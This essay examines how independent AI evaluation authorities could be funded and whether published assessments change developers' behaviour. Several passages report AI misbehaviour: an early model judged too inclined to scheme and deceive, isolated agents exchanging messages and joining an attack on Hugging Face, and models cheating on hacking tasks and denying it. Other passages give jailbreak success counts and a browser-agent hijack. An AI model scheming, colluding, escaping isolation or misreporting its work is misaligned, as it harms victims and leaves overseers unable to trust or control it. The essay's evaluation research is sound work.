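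In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose a larger pool of money. The leading companies would pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company in 2025, each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate, and companies that retaliated against them would face sanctions.

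A single $10 million contribution would pay for nearly six authorities like the one for pharmacy chatbots, so the sums are large enough. The formula is weaker, because a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending of its own, and one that owns them could argue that a new data centre is not for AI. A percentage of revenue from AI would be harder to avoid, though it would miss a company with a powerful model but no sales yet.

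Capital spending can also fall quickly, while the models already in use still need testing. If a company cut its spending from $100 billion to $40 billion, its contribution would drop from $50 million to $20 million. If the contribution were based on a three-year average of spending, it would drop only to $40 million in the first year.

The plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to bring in the founding members and the first money. A company could refuse to join, or could stop paying after an assessment it disliked. A levy required by law would prevent this. American listed companies already pay a compulsory fee, based mainly on their market value, to fund the board that inspects their auditors, and they can't withhold it if an inspection goes badly.

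In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models, with input from industry (Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026)). The model for it, Finra, oversees American stockbrokers and is funded mainly by fees from the firms it regulates. The fees make Finra stable and keep it off the federal budget. But an AI body funded this way would get both money and advice from the industry, so the law should fix the fee and keep companies out of decisions about individual tests.

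Small developers also have to be able to afford the levy. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market. At the average cost of $11,400, six assessments a year would come to $68,400. Google could easily pay that, but it might put a start-up with three employees out of business. A charge based on revenue would avoid this problem.

### Donors, governments and insurers

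Donors pay for much of the independent evaluation that exists now. METR lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AISI among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Donations have kept METR free of AI companies' money, and it has become stricter about this. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to limited donations from AI companies' employees, but it no longer accepts such donations.

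A body funded by donations risks depending on a few donors. Epoch AI gives amounts for roughly $50 million of the donations it has received, and about 96 percent of that money came from Coefficient Giving, including a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also has other income, such as payments from companies for research, but a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities would still seriously harm it. Donors also choose what gets tested. Those who worry about human extinction may pay generously for tests of weapons knowledge but see no reason to fund tests of pharmacy chatbots.

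Evaluators funded by donations also struggle to match industry salaries. Barnes says that fundraising limits METR's hiring to some degree, especially given what AI companies now pay. When the industry does well, evaluators can therefore lose staff just as the number of models to test goes up.

Governments have more money, and they can pay for public results. The UK's AISI had about £66 million a year in 2025, more than three times Epoch AI's largest grant. But the government can cut that budget after an election, or steer the institute's work away from hazards that embarrass a ministry. A grant fixed for five years would give a public authority some protection, though a determined government could still cancel it.

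Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have more reason than most to want accurate assessments. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection companies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. In the United States, car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings for free. Sharing the results suits the insurers because nearly all of them gain when people buy safer cars.

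AI insurance already involves some evaluation. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to Desai, the review combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. These tests most resemble the work of an evaluation authority, but they serve the company that wants the certificate.

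Insurers care only about harm that leads to claims. If parents can't sue over a chatbot's bad advice, its insurer has no reason to test for it, so Koivula and Tlaie want clear liability laws. They also doubt that the car model can cover systemic risks, because one faulty AI model could cause losses worldwide at once. After such a disaster, insurers would probably stop covering AI and paying for tests, just when buyers most needed them.

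### Choosing a mixture

| Who pays | Independence from developers | Stability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested company | Weak, because it can hire someone else | Poor after an unwelcome result | Ample for single tests, little for upkeep |
| Members, through dues | Moderate, because members help to shape the test | Fair if there are many members | Enough for a shared test |
| Companies, through an opt-in fee | Good if others assign the evaluator | Poor if companies can leave | Depends on the reward for joining |
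| Companies, through a voluntary fund | Good if outsiders run it | Fair, but follows AI spending | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Companies, through a legal levy | Good if the law fixes the fee | Good | As large as the law allows |
| Insurers | Good for harms they cover | Uncertain in a new market | Small so far |
| Buyers | Good | Poor, because others read for free | Small without a very large buyer |
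| Donors | Good, though donors choose the subject | Depends on a few foundations | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Government | Good, unless it favours a national champion | Changes with budgets and elections | Potentially the largest |

A levy required by law looks like the best way to fund an authority's basic costs, but no AI company pays one yet. Until one does, the most realistic source of money for a new authority is donors, preferably several who give multi-year grants. Developers could pay for each extra assessment in advance, at a published price equal to its $1,000 cost, so companies that release more often would pay more. At 120 assessments a year, these fees would bring in $120,000. Losing one company's fees would cost the authority $6,000, too little to be worth softening a result for.

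The authority would need a reserve for years when its income falls, because cancelling a full year of tests would save less than 10 percent of its budget. The rest would still go to staff and new questions. A reserve of six months' spending, about $855,000, would let it absorb a cut of a quarter in its other income for about two years without laying off staff.

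## Whether published assessments change what developers and buyers do

An authority with secure funding and sound tests could publish results for ten years without preventing any overdoses if nobody acted on them. The developer can fix the fault, buyers can choose a safer product, insurers and courts can make the unsafe one expensive to sell, and regulators can restrict it. It is easier to claim that an assessment led to any of these actions than to prove it.

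| Who acts | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It announces a fix | A repeat test finds the hazard less often |
| Buyers | They say they read assessments | Products just above a grade boundary sell better than those just below |
| Insurers and courts | An insurer asks to see an assessment | Premiums follow the results, or a judgment relies on them |
| Regulators | An official report cites a finding | An order or a condition of sale rests on it |

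Grade boundaries are useful for testing whether grades affect purchases because they separate products that are almost identical. If AILuminate's reference system breaks the rules in 2 percent of its answers, a chatbot that breaks them in 2.9 percent is graded Good, and one that breaks them in 3.1 percent is graded Fair. If hospitals bought far more of the first chatbot, the grade would be the most likely reason.

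An authority could also measure how publication affects developers. It would report every fault to the developer immediately, but choose at random which minor faults to publish right away and which to hold back for three months. If developers fixed the published faults sooner, publication would probably be the reason.

Changes in what developers fix and what buyers purchase matter only if they reduce harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems from attack, calls for studies of whether different assessors reach the same results and whether organisations that score well go on to have fewer security incidents. An evaluation authority would need the same two checks.

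### The Belfer study

The best evidence on developers comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on leading AI models, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings.

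Most of those findings did not identify a problem for a developer to fix. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or company that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. They then looked for responses to the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of them (86 percent) they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record.

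A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the outside finding. A developer that read a report and retrained its model without saying so would count as not having responded. The share of faults that developers left alone is therefore probably lower than 86 percent.

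The number of findings that developers left unfixed might be much lower than 154. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a survey of how the world's largest companies handle AI risks, also relies on public documents, and its researchers think they probably underestimated what companies do. But for a majority of the 179 findings to have led to a fix, developers would have had to repair 65 of the 154, or 42 percent, without saying so.

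The sample also has gaps. If an evaluator finds a fault before release and the developer fixes it, the finding may never appear in a public report, which makes developers look less responsive than they are. Some contracts also keep adverse findings out of public reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause, which lets a developer leave an assessment, can allow it to block such findings altogether. A finding from August 2026 was less than four months old when the study came out.

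Governments rarely took firm action either. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings (19 percent), but only one case of binding action.

They conclude that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, like those in the food, drug and transport industries. An evaluation authority could provide some of these procedures without new laws. It could give the developer 30 days to reply, print the reply beside the finding, and run the same test on the next version. The repeat test would show whether the developer had fixed the problem without announcing it, or had announced a fix that didn't work.

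### When developers acted and when they didn't

One of the clearest cases of outside testing changing a product involves ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that the UK institute, AISI, had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering changes.

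In another 2025 case, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for internal use, because the model was too inclined to scheme and deceive. Anthropic released a later version that it considered much improved. It is harder to tell whether Apollo's advice led to the changes in this case, because Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions and might have made the same changes anyway.

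Outsiders can also change what a company discloses. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. METR twice raised problems with the records it had received, and OpenAI invited the team back each time, supplying a more complete set the second time. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, so METR could not say whether they would work.

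A hazard can persist long after it is published, as cheating by AI agents shows. METR described the problem in detail in 2025. More than a year later, AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan's December 2026 results show low cheating rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models and very high rates for some rival models. Some developers have evidently made more progress than others, but the three bodies used different tests, and nobody can say how much publicity contributed to that progress.

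Repeated public grading hasn't reliably made companies keep their promises either. The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies on safety since 2024. In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. That same month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five companies with publishing fuller safety frameworks. It also noted that American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so the law may have contributed more to the improvement than the grades did.

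### What happened with crash ratings

Car safety ratings have a much longer record than AI assessments. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has published crash ratings since 1995. Its researchers found that drivers of cars with a good rating in its original frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. The study was observational, so the better-rated cars may have been safer in other ways, but nobody has yet shown a similar link between scores and harm for AI.

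Ratings can also influence buyers. In 1997 the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100 one star out of four for protecting adults. Sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making the car before the end of the year. The design dated from 1980 and was already near the end of its life, so the rating probably hastened its withdrawal rather than causing it.

The same institute also found that the improvement can be narrow, because some carmakers had strengthened only the side of the vehicle that it tested. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers redesigned their vehicles to pass. In 2016 the institute crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on this test, and only one performed well enough for a good rating on that side.

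McGregor and Hostetler point out that a car can't pass a good crash test without protecting the dummy. The results for the seven SUVs confirmed this, but in several of them the person in the next seat was less safe.

The institute responded by rating the passenger's side as well. In the first results, published in 2017, 10 of 13 midsize cars were rated good. But the institute found another gap in 2022 when it added a back-seat dummy to its original frontal test. Only 2 of 15 small SUVs were rated good and 9 were rated poor, although the front seats of such cars had been passing for years.

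AI developers may already be following this pattern. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tests how easily people can get past models' safeguards against helping with weapons and cyberattacks. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of xAI's Grok. An expert had found 10 jailbreaks that worked reliably on biological questions in Grok 4.3, and none worked in Grok 4.5. In chemistry, explosives, nuclear and radiological material, and cyberattacks, Grok 4.5 was about as easy to break or easier. FAR.AI didn't find out why. If xAI concentrated on biology because people test it most, a biology score alone would give a very misleading impression of the model's safeguards.

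### How existing bodies compare with the proposal

No existing body meets all five conditions of the full proposal, which are independence, protected tests, repeated testing, published estimates and stable funding. This is roughly where six of them stood in late 2026:

| Body | Independence | Protected tests | Repeated testing | Published estimates | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | From developers, not ministers | Mostly | Yes | Selected results | Government budget |
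| CAISI (US) | From developers, not the administration | Yes | Yes | Few | Government budget |
| METR | No company payments, but free computing | Partly | Yes | Yes, with redactions | Mostly donations |
| MLCommons | Developers are members | Yes | Yes | Grades | Members' dues |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Non-profit, but also tests for developers | Partly | Promised | Yes | Grants and contracts |
| Gray Swan | Sells testing to developers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sales |

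Gray Swan's tracker looks most like an evaluation authority. The company keeps its test items private, runs them on each new release and had published 78 model reports by early December. It also publishes a log of changes and provides a way to report errors. But it lacks financial distance from the companies it ranks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers leading developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that accompanies a new model. The tracker has an independence policy, but Gray Swan is a start-up, and a developer's decision to buy or cancel could still matter to it.

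MLCommons has the same weakness in a different form, because companies whose models it grades are among its members.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeated tests over several years, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. But AISI mostly measures what models can do when someone deliberately tries to get them to do it, as on its cyber ranges, and it chooses which results to publish. It doesn't publish a regular estimate of how often ordinary users encounter a hazard, and CAISI publishes less than AISI does.

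METR can publish more freely than most evaluators. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it non-public information for one report without requiring their approval to publish. Money is METR's weak point, since the Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, which a donor-funded body might struggle to replace. Being independent of companies also doesn't satisfy every critic. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI safety.

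FAR.AI's leaderboard began only in July 2026, so it does not yet have a long series of results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that FAR.AI withheld some attacks, but leading developers can request the unredacted report. This incomplete secrecy matters less than it would for a list of questions, because FAR.AI's software can combine its building blocks into more than 100 million attacks. A developer that trained its model to resist nearly all of them would have made a real improvement.

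### A good grade can make people careless

A pharmacy might check its chatbot's answers less carefully once the chatbot has a good grade. Suppose an ordinary chatbot gets 1 percent of doses wrong, and a pharmacist catches 90 percent of the errors. Customers receive a wrong dose 0.1 percent of the time. If the pharmacy switches to a well-graded chatbot that gets 0.5 percent wrong, but the pharmacist trusts it more and catches only 60 percent of the errors, customers receive a wrong dose 0.2 percent of the time, twice as often as before.

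Factory inspections have given false assurance. In 2012 the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi received a certificate for decent working conditions, and a few weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, a study of such inspections by the campaign group Partners for Dignity & Rights, contrasts what auditors recorded in one case with what workers later told journalists.

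Evaluators are modest about their own results. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described an evaluation as a snapshot and said the science was too new to certify any system as safe. Such warnings help careful readers, but a grade reaches more people than the caveats published with it. An authority could strengthen the warning by stating what the buyer still has to do. In the pharmacy report, for example, it could state that the figures assume a pharmacist checks every answer about a child's dose.

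A second worry is that tests can reveal hazards but can't prove there are none. In one example, FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of attacks and 500 chosen by an expert on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemistry. Random search found 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every combination tried.

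By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to 3 in 1,000, so as many as 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations could still work. The number could be higher, because the AI judges missed some successful jailbreaks and FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

Even without proof of safety, a government can learn from the result that two models are far easier to misuse than two others. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal attack on either of the stronger models by its method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. It suggests that governments buy only AI systems that meet its minimum standard, which would give the developers of the weaker models a commercial reason to catch up.

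Secrecy and fresh questions make developers less likely to optimise for a test, but the crash ratings show that the choice of hazards matters as much. Developers can see from a published report that the authority tests children's doses but not, for example, doses for pregnant women. The authority could therefore test a few extra hazards each year, drawn at random from a long public list, and name them only in the final report, so that developers would have to prepare for the whole list.

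### One authority or several

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a single industry body to test advanced models in September 2026. Such a body would make results easy to compare, but anything it left out would be missing for the whole industry. If everyone relied on it and it never asked about pregnancy, for example, no published figure would show a problem in that area.

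A second authority catches hazards that the first misses only if it has different weaknesses. Suppose each of two authorities misses 20 percent of serious hazards. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard only 4 percent of the time. But if half of each one's misses have a common cause, perhaps because neither tests in Somali, and the rest are unrelated, that figure rises to about 11 percent.

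Two parties rarely report results for the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) analyses about 102,000 published results and finds that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. Some hazards also get far more attention than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside bodies that had tested for a single company. Five of them tested for biological risks, while Apollo Research tested for covert and deceptive behaviour, and METR for sabotage and the automation of AI research. Another evaluator would add more by repeating Apollo's work than by testing for biological risks again.

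Authorities will sometimes disagree, and readers need to know why. Shvartsman explains in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* that Cisco ranks models in their basic configuration, without additional safeguards. A model that relies on separate filters could therefore do badly in Cisco's ranking but well in a test of the finished product. Rankings can also change while the models stay the same. Three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 lost between 11 and 18 points in one 2026 update to the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* of F5, another security company. Their weights are public and fixed, so the most likely explanation is a change in the test.

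The greater danger is that a company will quote only the result it likes. Suppose a chatbot gets 6 percent of questions about children's medicines wrong, and three honest authorities each ask it 250 such questions. Chance alone will make their figures differ, and the lowest of the three will average about 4.7 percent. A company that advertised only that figure would typically understate its chatbot's error rate by more than a fifth.

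If all three authorities publish, the extra tests help, because their combined 750 questions give a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a single test. They can all publish if each one tests the public product and doesn't need the company's permission. For tests that depend on private access, Kalkar and colleagues want the official body that approves evaluators to receive every full report, including the confidential parts. That body could then see when a company had hired three evaluators and quoted only one, if evaluators also had to register each test before starting it.

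Random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would prevent a company from choosing the most lenient evaluator. The authorities would also have to resist competing for companies' approval, which is easier if their income doesn't depend on it. They could share a list of known hazards and records of past incidents, so that no authority overlooked something another had already found. Each could still write its own questions and keep them secret from the others.
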